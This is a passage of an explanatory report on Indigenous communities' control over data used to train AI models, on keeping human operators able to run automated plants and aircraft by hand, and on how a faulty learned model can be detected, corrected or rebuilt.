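WildTrack, an American non-profit, has trained a model to identify animals from photographs of their footprints. Its co-founder Zoe Jewell got the idea while working with trackers in Zimbabwe who followed black rhinos. According to Mongabay's *Tracking footprints to monitor wildlife* (2024), the model recognises 17 species and has supported anti-poaching work in Botswana. Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence could soon turn anyone into an expert tracker* describes a researcher who spent five months photographing hyena prints on Namibia's coast so that WildTrack could extend the model.

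Retraining can therefore keep such a model developing without any Indigenous tracker, which Agrawal did not foresee. However, the model has learned only a small part of tracking. It can identify a leopard's print, whereas /Ui G/Aqo could work out what the wild dogs had done. WildTrack was also still trying to get its AI to recognise individual animals. If park managers replaced their trackers with a phone, they would lose the ability to interpret everything else on the ground.

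A model can also reduce the supply of new records. Suppose a model trained on hunters' reports marks safe routes over sea ice, and young hunters start to follow the map. Their new reports will come almost entirely from the marked routes. If the current shifts and opens a better route, they will not report it, so retraining on their reports will not reveal it. Older hunters could correct the map as long as some of them still explore.

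### CyberTracker

Louis Liebenberg, a South African who had lived with San hunters, began developing CyberTracker with Indigenous trackers in the 1990s. It is a free phone application for recording tracks and other signs of wildlife. Some of the best trackers cannot read, so they choose icons for the species, number and sex of the animals and for the habitat, and the phone adds the location.

CyberTracker collects observations, and the accounts of it mention no trained model. It matters to Agrawal's argument because the same organisation also certifies trackers, which helps them find paid work. The best San trackers then train and assess younger ones, according to IUCN's *Traditional knowledge certified for wildlife conservation*. UNESCO (2025) reports that certification has helped Juǀ'hoansi trackers get better jobs and wages. In May 2025 it brought some of them to Tanzania to train with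 the Hadzabe, another hunter-gatherer people, who could eventually run the examinations themselves.

Six Juǀ'hoansi had become master trackers by 2024, and eight more were trying to qualify. One tracker, /Ukxa Qam, told Selibas that the application had led many people to pay attention to animals they do not hunt, such as pangolins. This is fairly good evidence that the practice is still developing, although it comes from people involved in the project. The certificates and wages may have contributed more to this development than the software.

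CyberTracker's *The Kalahari San Master Tracker Programme* (2022) estimates that about 90 per cent of the elder master trackers Liebenberg had worked with since 1985 had died, and that only 15 people in the Nyae Nyae Conservancy still hunted with bows in 2018. Njoxlau Kashe, a master tracker certified by the programme, feared that the skill was quickly being forgotten, according to the Jacksonville Free Press's *Footprints In The Sands*.

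The trackers' control over the data is less clear than their benefit from the work. Selibas reports that records from a 2023 training exercise were to go into a database available to people around the world. Someone could train a model on records like these without employing a tracker again. In *Tracking Science*, Liebenberg, //Ao and colleagues (2021), including many San master trackers, object to calling such people "local knowledge holders", because trackers also form hypotheses and produce new knowledge. Replacing them with a model would therefore be a loss, since a dataset contains only what they have already found.

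### SIKU

SIKU, an Inuit platform named after the Inuktitut word for sea ice, began with elders and hunters in Sanikiluaq who wanted to document changes in the ice. The Arctic Eider Society, a local non-profit, built it with them. Inuit began logging water temperature, salinity and wildlife observations in 2015 (Cordova Times, 2024). Since 2019, SIKU has also been a social network where people post photographs and notes about hunts and ice conditions.

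Officials and companies had long dismissed what Inuit told them. Lucassie Arragutainaq, a co-founder of the society, said in the article republished by Resilience that hunters can now document it "in a way that [other] people will understand". Hunters who want a say in how officials manage wildlife have a practical reason to do this, and here they choose which evidence to present, though Agrawal might see it as another case of Indigenous knowledge having to meet outsiders' standards.

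Under the rules in SIKU's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, the person who posts an observation owns it. Data sovereignty is a people's or community's claim to govern data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge. Before a research project can use someone's posts, that person must agree to join the project and then confirm each post separately. Other users may be able to see a post about thin ice, but they may not export it. The Arctic Eider Society, which runs SIKU, stores the data in Canada but does not own it. The society is consulting on a proposal to let users pass control of their data to their descendants.

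These rules cover projects and downloads but do not mention training a model. A project could presumably train one only if its agreement with users allowed it. SIKU's effect on hunting skill is also uncertain. Elders hoped it would pass knowledge to younger people, and a warning about thin ice can help them. But Hager (2023), in *SIKU*, notes that checking the ice still requires traditional tools. To find out whether young hunters are learning more, someone would have to test them on the ice without their phones.

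### Te Hiku Media's speech models

The clearest case of a community training its own model is Te Hiku Media, a radio station and technology organisation that belongs collectively to five Māori iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand. Its archive contains recordings of native speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, and transcribing them by hand was slow. Language is part of ecological knowledge because much of what elders know about a place is in the names and stories they use for it.

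To train a speech recogniser, Te Hiku needed recordings matched to text. It started with elders but then had to include children and learners. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days. This produced about 300 hours of speech, or roughly seven minutes a person. NVIDIA, which supplies some of the software, gives the model's accuracy as 92 per cent.

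Te Hiku Media bought its own computer for training, partly to keep control of the data, according to 1619 Education's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Te Hiku Media also wrote the *Kaitiakitanga License*, based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under this licence, the organisation remains the guardian of its speech tools. It rejects simple open access, arguing that this would let outsiders colonise Māori digitally. Under a version for its transcription service, whoever submits a recording remains its guardian and decides whether it may be used to improve the model.

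Te Hiku's speech recogniser is the strongest evidence against Agrawal's prediction that stored knowledge goes stale. Mahelona and Jones (2020) explain in *Indigenous ASR* that it speeds up the transcription of native speakers' recordings, which makes an old archive easier for living speakers to use. Te Hiku has also released Rongo, a pronunciation practice app. According to ITU, Rongo aims to "restore the native sound of the language" and limit the influence of English. Fluent speakers could judge whether it succeeds by comparing recordings of learners from before and after they used it.

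Models for small languages may need even less data. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that Keegan and Eng built from under eight hours of good recordings. It runs on a local machine without an internet connection, so a community could use it without sending anything to a technology company. They measured how intelligible it was by the word error rate:

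$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the original text, and $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript of the voice. The voice's error rate was 6.78 per cent, or about 68 errors per 1,000 words. A voice could do well on this measure and still sound foreign, so a professional evaluator also assessed this one's pronunciation, and 68 fluent speakers compared it with human speech.

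Te Hiku's success only partly refutes Agrawal. It shows that knowledge can keep developing after it is stored, but it also meets his main condition, because the people whose language is stored control the archive and the model. Te Hiku also had help that few communities can expect, including NZ$13 million from the government for a seven-year project. According to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, one aim of that project is to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools.

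### The dispute over Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. The true amount may be smaller. OpenAI's researchers found that most of the audio labelled as Welsh in their translation data was English that software had mislabelled, and some of the Māori audio may have been mislabelled too.

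*OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), written by four people connected with Te Hiku, criticised the release. Its main questions, which Willison (2023) quotes, were where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from the data and release the result openly. A radio station that puts an elder's interview online for people to hear has not thereby agreed to let a company train a model on her voice.

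In Business Day's *Indigenous groups in New Zealand and US take issue with some AI* (2023), Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru says that "data is like our land and natural resources". The comparison fits control better than loss, because Te Hiku still had its recordings after OpenAI had used similar ones. But Māori could lose the chance to decide which dialects a model learns, what it is for, and who earns money from it. OpenAI's Whisper is free and may help people transcribe and revive small languages, which is a real benefit, but OpenAI could have asked before using the recordings.

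### What the principles and treaties require

The best-known rules on Indigenous data have little legal force of their own. First Nations in Canada began developing OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998 in connection with a health survey. Possession means physically holding the data. A community that relies on somebody else's server may have trouble enforcing the other three principles. OCAP becomes binding when a First Nation writes it into a research agreement or its own laws.

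The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They respond to the usual principles of open science, which aim to make data easy to find and reuse, by adding the questions of who benefits from the reuse and who can forbid it. Funders and journals can make CARE a condition of their support, but companies that scrape the web usually haven't agreed to any such condition.

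Local Contexts, an organisation that supports Indigenous communities, provides labels that a community can attach to a recording or database. A label might explain that only women should hear a song, or that a story should be told only in winter. The labels inform users but are not legally binding. A program that collects audio for training may discard the label with the rest of the web page, so the people training the model never see it.

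The treaty closest to this subject covers only a small part of it. In May 2024, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted a treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. A patent applicant whose invention is based on such knowledge must disclose which Indigenous people or local community provided it, if the applicant knows. A firm that used a model to find a healer's remedy and then patented a drug based on it might have to name the healer's community. The treaty does not require consent or profit-sharing, and it does not apply to a firm that trains a model but never seeks a patent. It takes effect three months after 15 parties have joined, and binds only those that join.

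The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) is much broader. Article 31 recognises their right to control and develop their traditional knowledge, but the declaration does not bind states as a treaty would. In 2025 the UN devoted its annual day for Indigenous peoples to artificial intelligence, and UNESCO's training with the San and Hadzabe continues into 2026. This work may influence national laws, but Te Hiku cannot enforce any of it against OpenAI.

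### Why withdrawn data stay in the weights

SIKU can delete a hunter's post and the post is gone. Removing a recording from a trained model is much harder, because training has already used it to change the weights. A simplified version of one training step is:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t; x_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the set of weights before the step, $x_t$ is the recording, $\eta$ scales the step, and $\nabla \ell$ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, which is why it is subtracted. The size and direction of each step depend on the weights learned from earlier recordings.

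Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and training on each recording moves it halfway towards that recording's target value. The first target is 10, so the weight moves to 5. The second is 4, so it moves to 4.5. If the first speaker withdraws her recording, subtracting the 5 it added would leave −0.5, but a model trained only on the second recording would have ended at 2. An engineer has to retrain the model from the start without her recording to get the right value.

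Retraining a model without the removed data takes seconds if the model has one weight. For Whisper, it would mean repeating training on the other 99.8 per cent of the audio. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a request on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how their data may be used, then retraining the model without the Māori language and releasing it. Somebody replied that the request was on the page of an English-only version. Even if OpenAI had retrained the multilingual version, it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

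Engineers are developing machine unlearning methods, which adjust a trained model's weights to weaken the influence of chosen data and take less computation than retraining. It is hard to prove that this has removed the knowledge rather than just made the model less likely to reveal it. Developers can also prepare for withdrawals by training separate models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers, so that they have to retrain only the affected model. Te Hiku has an easier task because it controls its model and started with only 300 hours of recorded speech.

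Regulators can sometimes order a company to delete a whole model. In 2021 the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The order depended on consumer law, and deletion works best while a company has the only copy of the model.

### Openness, refusal and use

Indigenous people disagree about how much to share. Te Hiku considers simple open access dangerous. /Ukxa Qam was pleased that, thanks to CyberTracker, "people are seeing our culture", and the trackers who wrote with Liebenberg want to participate fully in international science. These positions partly reflect different circumstances. Juǀ'hoansi trackers may get work when conservationists see what they can do, whereas Te Hiku has to worry that a large company will offer a Māori speech service built on Māori voices.

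Some go further and defend the refusal to share knowledge. The Mohawk anthropologist Audra Simpson left out of her research what people did not want to tell and what could harm the community if published. On this view, a gap in a dataset may be deliberate, and an engineer should not try to fill it. Refusal can also be selective. Te Hiku rejects OpenAI's way of collecting data but still uses NVIDIA's tools.

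Christen points out in *Opening Archives* that public debates about digital access often allow only two positions, open or closed. Most arrangements Indigenous communities have built fall between the two. A hunter can show a post to other users without letting a scientist download it, and an iwi can allow a recording to be transcribed but not broadcast again. Such distinctions are harder to maintain in a model, because a recording added to the training data for one purpose can influence every answer the model gives.

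A community that is unsure about sharing its recordings can wait and decide later, whereas once others have copied a model trained on them, it cannot take them back. This is a strong reason for caution when the knowledge is sacred or commercially valuable. Waiting is riskier when the last people who hold the knowledge are old, because it may die with them. Even then, a community can record its elders and pay them to teach without letting anyone train a model on the recordings.

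## Keeping people able to run operations by hand

When an automatic controller fails, the person who has to take over may have spent months only watching it work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant can therefore make its operators' job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the ones nobody could work out how to automate, which are mostly watching the controller and taking over when something goes wrong.

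Taking over a process by hand requires skill. An experienced operator can move it smoothly to a new level with a few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge thought operators who stop practising lose their sense of when and how far to move a control, so a veteran who has only watched for a year may perform like a beginner. He also needs more skill than usual, because he takes over when something has already gone wrong. If the temperature then swings, he may not know whether the plant is faulty or he has overcorrected.

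An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Somebody who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has no time for this. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the first automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

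Watching is difficult too, because even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice if an alarm stops working. Making operators log the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

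### When the controller is a learned model

Bainbridge thought that if operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Engineers can do this with written rules, but not with a learned model whose weights nobody can interpret. ENEOS's operators can switch their controller off at any time, but they have to judge from its results when to do so, and an odd valve movement may be an efficient adjustment or the first sign of trouble.

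Operators may also have little experience of the unfamiliar conditions in which a learned model is most likely to fail. The model's opacity makes it harder to decide when to take over, but not necessarily harder to run the plant afterwards, because that requires understanding the plant rather than the model. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents doing office work. These supervisors also have to judge when to step in.

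### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator. The pilots had almost 18,000 hours of flying experience on average. They flew into an airport most of them did not know, with a co-pilot who carried out instructions but gave no advice.

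The researchers first tested how well pilots flew by hand. Sixteen pilots flew a programmed route with the autopilot, then without it but with a display showing them how to move the controls, and then with neither. Only two said they ever practised with both switched off, but the group still did well. On the arrival, with neither aid, they left the assigned course in one of 48 cases and the assigned altitude in five. With the autopilot, they left the course in none and the altitude in one, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Pilots struggled more in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

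The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons and paper charts. All had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the beacon and fly to it. But four did not set the right course for the final approach, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude on the chart. Only one pilot completed the flight without a significant error.

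Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings for those failures. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still followed it more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, even though the cockpit had other working altimeters. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, and half triggered it at least four times.

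The pilots' hand control was mostly intact, which contradicts part of Bainbridge's argument, but the results support the part about knowledge and diagnosis. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found much the same split in pilots who stopped flying for four months. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they could not measure how much anyone had lost. Airline pilots also still take off and land by hand. A plant operator who never touches a valve gets less practice and may lose more hand skill.

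About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, the researchers asked pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the route while the computer flew it. If so, pilots might keep some of their skill by watching the automation more closely, without switching it off, although people find it hard to watch a system closely when it seldom fails.

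### What aviation rules require

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, requires pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in training, including slow flight, flying without reliable airspeed readings, instrument departures and arrivals, and recovering from a bounced landing.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is not legally binding, encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights, at least occasionally for the whole departure and arrival. The captain judges whether the weather, traffic and crew make this sensible, and some procedures require the autopilot. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. It also warns that familiar, repeated exercises may not reveal how skilled a pilot is, and recommends unexpected ones as well.

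### Norsk Hydro, 2019

On 19 March 2019, ransomware locked files across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 170 plants. Briggs (2019) describes the response in detail in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, an article written for Microsoft, which helped the company recover. Norsk Hydro shut down its network and refused to pay. Executives wrote warnings by hand, photographed them and texted the pictures to managers around the world. Local print shops turned the pictures into posters telling staff not to connect any device.

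Claims Journal (2019) reported that the company switched its molten aluminium lines, which have to run day and night, to manual operation. Moody's notes that several plants that press aluminium into shapes had to shut down. At one of these plants in Norway, managers searched paper files to complete customers' orders. Retired employees who remembered the old paper system volunteered to come back. The company also told Norway's safety regulator, Havtil, that keeping its factories separate from its office computers had helped it keep producing.

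The losses varied across the company. According to BTW Media, the energy and bauxite businesses were running normally early on, while the division that presses aluminium lost the most production. Claims Journal reported that most operations were back to normal or nearly so by 5 April, although invoices were still late. *Cyber Attack on Norsk Hydro* (2019), by the industrial security vendor Awen Collective, says that some parts of the business were still working by hand and were only 85 per cent as effective as usual. Briggs puts the total cost at about $71 million.

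Much of what Norsk Hydro had lost was information, such as customers' orders, and people could recover some of it from paper and memory. As at Ford, this worked partly because people with the old know-how were still available. A company that went paperless 30 years ago could not count on finding such people.

### Ukraine's power grid, 2015

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control screens of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations while the operators watched. About 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers also destroyed software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers again from the control room.

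Field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. According to SANS, an institute that trains security specialists, the staff restored all service within three to six hours. This depended on having breakers that people could operate on site and enough staff who knew how. SANS warned that utilities with more automation might be unable to restore large parts of their grids this way.

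SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the country's power system as low, because the outage was short and reached few of the country's customers. But the distributors could not trust their networks afterwards. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, report that the worst-hit companies ran in manual mode for months. Restoring power took one afternoon and evening of hard work, but running by hand for months requires enough trained people for every shift.

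### Airport check-in, 2025

In September 2025 ransomware disabled check-in and boarding software that Collins Aerospace supplies to many airlines. The attack disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports, among others. Staff at Brussels checked in and boarded passengers by hand, using laptops and handwritten boarding passes. This was much slower, and the airport asked airlines to cancel nearly 140 of the 276 departures scheduled for Monday 22 September. The staff knew what to do, but there were too few of them to do it at the usual speed. British Airways reportedly kept running normally at Heathrow because it had a backup system.

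None of these three failures involved a learned controller. They show what people need in order to work without automation, but not how well people would notice that a model had started making bad decisions.

### What practice costs

Bainbridge suggested that each operator could control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Suppose a plant runs continuously and each of its 20 operators needs 12 hours of hand operation a quarter, one at a time. They would run the plant by hand for 960 hours a year, or about 11 per cent of the time. The 12 hours is a guess, and the FAA warns airlines against guesses of this kind.

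The plant still produces during practice, so the cost depends on how much worse it runs by hand. If output falls by 5 per cent, 960 hours of practice cost as much as 48 hours of full production. The benefit comes when the automation fails. Practice pays for itself if failures happen more often than:

$$f = \frac{H\,d}{L\,(q_1 - q_0)}$$

Here $f$ is the number of failures a year, $H$ is the hours of practice, $d$ is the share of output lost during practice, and $L$ is the length of a failure in hours. Practised operators would produce a share $q_1$ of normal output during a failure, and unpractised operators would produce a share $q_0$.

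Suppose a failure lasts two weeks (336 hours) and practised operators reach 85 per cent of normal output. If unpractised operators could not run the plant at all, practice would save about 286 hours of production per failure, and would be worthwhile if a failure happened at least once every six years. If unpractised operators could manage 60 per cent, practice would save only 84 hours, and would be worthwhile only if a failure happened at least once every 21 months or so. Because the result depends so much on how well unpractised operators perform, a plant should find that out before deciding how much practice to schedule. The calculation leaves out accidents, which could matter far more than lost production.

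The plant can spend less time on practice by keeping only some operators in practice and rotating them across shifts. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so it might choose eight of its 20 operators, which leaves a few to spare for illness and holidays. Between them, the eight would need 384 hours of practice a year, or 4.4 per cent of running time. One of them would always have to be on duty, and the other 12 might resent losing the more interesting part of the job. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

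Practice on a simulator takes no running time, but 20 operators would still need 960 paid hours, a little over half of one full-time job. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. Simulators also let people practise emergencies that nobody would cause on purpose. They cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving rather than a fixed response to each fault. If a company uses the same simulator to train its operators and its controller, any mistake in the simulator could cause errors in both.

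Planned switch-offs test what a simulator leaves out. A crew that runs the real plant by hand for a day may discover that a valve has seized, that the printed instructions describe equipment that no longer exists, or that the only person who knows a procedure is on holiday. Even one or two switch-offs a year could reveal such problems, but would give each of 20 operators very little time at the controls. A plant could therefore use a simulator for regular practice and an occasional switch-off to check that the practice works on the real equipment. It could schedule the switch-off for a calm day and keep the automatic safety systems on throughout.

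### When manual fallback is the wrong answer

Hand operation can be more dangerous than the failure it is meant to cover. SANS notes that running a power grid without its automated control centre is itself risky. Practice also carries some risk, since an operator who is out of practice could damage a plant that was running well. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are cheap and simple to stop.

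Some failures happen too fast for anyone to respond. Bainbridge's example was a pressurised water nuclear reactor, where a fault can develop within seconds and without warning. She argued that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. Manual fallback makes most sense for processes slow enough to give people time to think and too costly to stop, such as Norsk Hydro's lines of molten aluminium.

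In other cases, a second automatic system may do better than a person. Suppose a controller is out of action 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If an equally reliable backup fails independently, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as an attack on a shared network, both will be down for about nine and a half hours. The backup should therefore differ from the main system as much as possible. A simple controller with written rules might keep a plant running safely at lower output while the learned model is off, and operators could follow what it was doing.

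A backup helps only if a person or a monitoring system detects that the main controller has failed. Failure is easy to detect when the controller stops, but harder when it keeps running and makes poor decisions. Engineers can install three controllers and follow the majority, as some aircraft systems do, but three models trained on the same records may all make the same mistake.

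## Correcting and rebuilding a system whose know-how sits in a model

Switching off a faulty model is a temporary measure, and somebody still has to repair or replace it. For example, a hospital's triage model might have learned from experienced nurses to treat a fast pulse as a sign of danger. Then a nearby heart clinic closes, and the hospital starts seeing many more patients on beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart. A few of them are bleeding internally but have a normal pulse, so the model gives them a low priority. The hospital now has to notice the mistake, find its cause, work out the right answer, change the model and check the change.

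### Noticing the mistake and finding its cause

A nurse may notice the problem with the first such patient, because he is pale and sweating. The hospital's figures would also show it, but more slowly. Suppose the model gives 50 patients a day a low priority, and 1 in 100 of them normally ends up in intensive care. If that rate doubles, the hospital will see about seven such patients in a week instead of three or four, which could easily be chance. After a month it will have seen about 30 instead of 15, which is unlikely to be chance.

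The nurse still has to check the system's output carefully, though. Crowston and Bolici argue in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* that experts are better at assessing a system's output. But they also describe an experiment in which recruiters judged job applications with AI systems of different quality. Expert recruiters with the less accurate system checked the applications more carefully and judged them more accurately than those with the better system. Among recruiters with the better system, the experienced ones did worse than the less experienced ones. One remedy is to add a few cases with deliberate mistakes, as airports add pictures of weapons to luggage scans to keep screeners alert.

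To find the cause of a model's errors, engineers can compare the notes of the patients it got wrong. If the notes list medicines, a program may find that most of these patients take beta blockers. If the notes don't list medicines, a nurse or pharmacist has to suspect the connection.

Engineers can also try to trace a decision to the training records behind it. The most direct test is to retrain the model without one record and see whether the decision changes, but repeating this for thousands of records would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. A program calculates how each record changed the model's weights and whether a change in that direction makes the decision more or less likely. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. They had to approximate heavily, and the influence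 on an output was usually spread across many pieces of text. The method also requires the training records, which a hospital that rents its model may not have.

Even perfect tracing might not help much with the beta blocker mistake. It would lead to thousands of records in which nurses rightly let patients with a normal pulse wait. The model went wrong because other records were missing, and it takes some knowledge of the drug to see which ones.

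### Supplying the right answer

The hospital eventually learns which patients were bleeding, so outcomes can provide some of the right answers, but they can also mislead. In a well-known American case, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, and the treatment had worked. Doctors recognised at once that treating these patients as low risk would be dangerous.

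Another model can sometimes supply the answer too. Textbooks explain that beta blockers can hide a fast pulse, so a general language model may well suggest that explanation. It is less likely to help with know-how that nobody has written down. For that, the hospital needs someone who can say what she would have done, as DAgger requires.

### Changing the model and checking the change

In the simplest repair, engineers add a written rule and leave the weights alone. The rule might, for example, send every patient on beta blockers to a nurse. This works well as long as there are few such rules and somebody keeps them up to date.

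Retraining repeats the training with the new cases included. It requires the old records and enough computing power, and it can alter decisions that were already right. Training further on the new cases alone takes less computing power, but the model may get worse at what it used to do well, so engineers usually mix in some old records.

Model editing changes a small part of the weights directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues showed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) that one part of a language model can work rather like a lookup table. A simplified version of their edit is:

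$$W' = W + \frac{(v^{*} - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Here $W$ is the table of weights, and $k$ is the pattern of numbers that a subject such as the Eiffel Tower produces inside the model. The original table returns $Wk$, which leads to the answer "Paris". The engineers' new table, $W'$, returns $v^{*}$ instead, which leads to "Rome". But the output also changes for any other pattern that overlaps with $k$. If the overlap is 0.3, the output for that pattern shifts by 30 per cent of the adjustment made for $k$. The full method reduces this side effect but does not remove it.

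Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that edited models often failed to adjust related facts. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, might still recommend the Paris metro to reach it. Other researchers have found that a long series of edits damages a model's general ability. Most of this work concerns single facts, whereas a triage decision depends on many signs together. As of 2026, training on new cases still seems to be the more dependable way to change a skill.

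Engineers can check the repair by running the old and new versions on last year's notes. If 20,000 patients came in and the new version changes the priority of 1 per cent of them, a nurse has 200 cases to read. Automatic tests can confirm that the model still handles familiar cases. The nurse can add invented cases, such as a patient whose pacemaker keeps his pulse steady, to see whether the repair covers only beta blockers.

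### Where new records come from

Once nurses mostly accept the model's decisions, the hospital's new records contain fewer independent judgements. A simple formula shows how this affects the supply:

$$D^{*} = \frac{rn}{\delta}$$

Here $n$ is the number of nurses who still judge patients themselves, $r$ is the number of useful records each produces in a year, and $\delta$ is the share of records that goes out of date each year. The number of current records settles at $D^{*}$, where new records replace the outdated ones. With 100 nurses, 50 records each and 20 per cent going out of date, the hospital keeps 25,000 current records. With ten nurses, it keeps 2,500. If only 2 per cent went out of date each year, ten nurses could maintain 25,000. The loss of practitioners therefore matters most in work that changes quickly. The loss could also lead to further loss, as in the tipping point model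 of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, if the remaining nurses stop learning as well.

Filling the gap with the model's own output can lose rare cases. Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 100 records. If a model reproduces that rate exactly and generates 100 records, there is a 37 per cent chance ($0.99^{100}$) that none of them contains the fault. A new model trained only on those records would have no examples of it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss of variety when they trained each version of a language model on text generated by the previous one. The text eventually turned into nonsense, although keeping a tenth of the original data slowed the decline considerably. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models did not collapse if researchers kept all the original data and added the generated text to it. That is reassuring for a hospital with a good archive, but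 the archive still contains few patients from the closed heart clinic.

*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which AI depends on workers' data. Firms collect data from their workers or buy it elsewhere, and can automate a job partly or fully once they have enough. The paper simulates 20 years in which AI becomes 90 per cent cheaper to adopt, affects nine times as much work and uses data that goes out of date 90 per cent more slowly. In the simulation, long-run unemployment stayed below 6.5 per cent because workers retrained and remained useful both in production and as a source of data.

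This result assumes that AI needs workers' data, and the evidence for that is mixed. At American firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022, wages grew 2 to 3 per cent more for the workers most exposed to it than for their colleagues. This is consistent with their data being valuable, but they may instead have had skills that were in demand. Exposed workers lost out at firms that were cutting staff. Only 9 per cent of firms that had tested AI said that access to data had hindered its use. Chequer and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may miss the effects of recent language models.

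The claim that AI "certainly won't improve" by training on its own output goes too far. AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing itself, because the rules of chess determine who has won. The controller at Yokkaichi learned on a simulator, so if the plant changes, engineers can update the simulator and retrain the controller, even if nobody has touched a valve for years. Sensors can also record vibration or temperature more consistently than a person can.

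This is a strong reply where somebody can measure success quickly and failed attempts do little harm. Even in those cases, people have to notice that the simulator no longer matches the plant and decide what counts as success. The reply is weaker for a hospital, which cannot let a triage model learn by trial and error how long a bleeding patient can wait.

### Rebuilding from papers

A model may also become unavailable if its supplier goes out of business or withdraws it. People then have to rebuild the skill from whatever is left, and the best evidence on how hard this is predates machine learning.

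In the early 1970s Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser first built in Canada. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody had built a working one from written sources alone. The successful laboratories had all been in contact with people who had already built one, and advice from a go-between who hadn't was not enough. For example, one wire had to be short, and some builders who didn't know its length mattered got it right only because they had copied the layout of a working laser.

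This was the kind of knowledge Collins later called relational, so fuller papers would have helped. But a visitor can copy a detail such as the wire even if neither she nor her host notices that it matters.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this idea to nuclear weapons, using the historical record and designers' recollections. They argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and later designers would partly have to reinvent them. An article in The Independent predicted that people starting again would fail at first and learn "only slowly and painfully". Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

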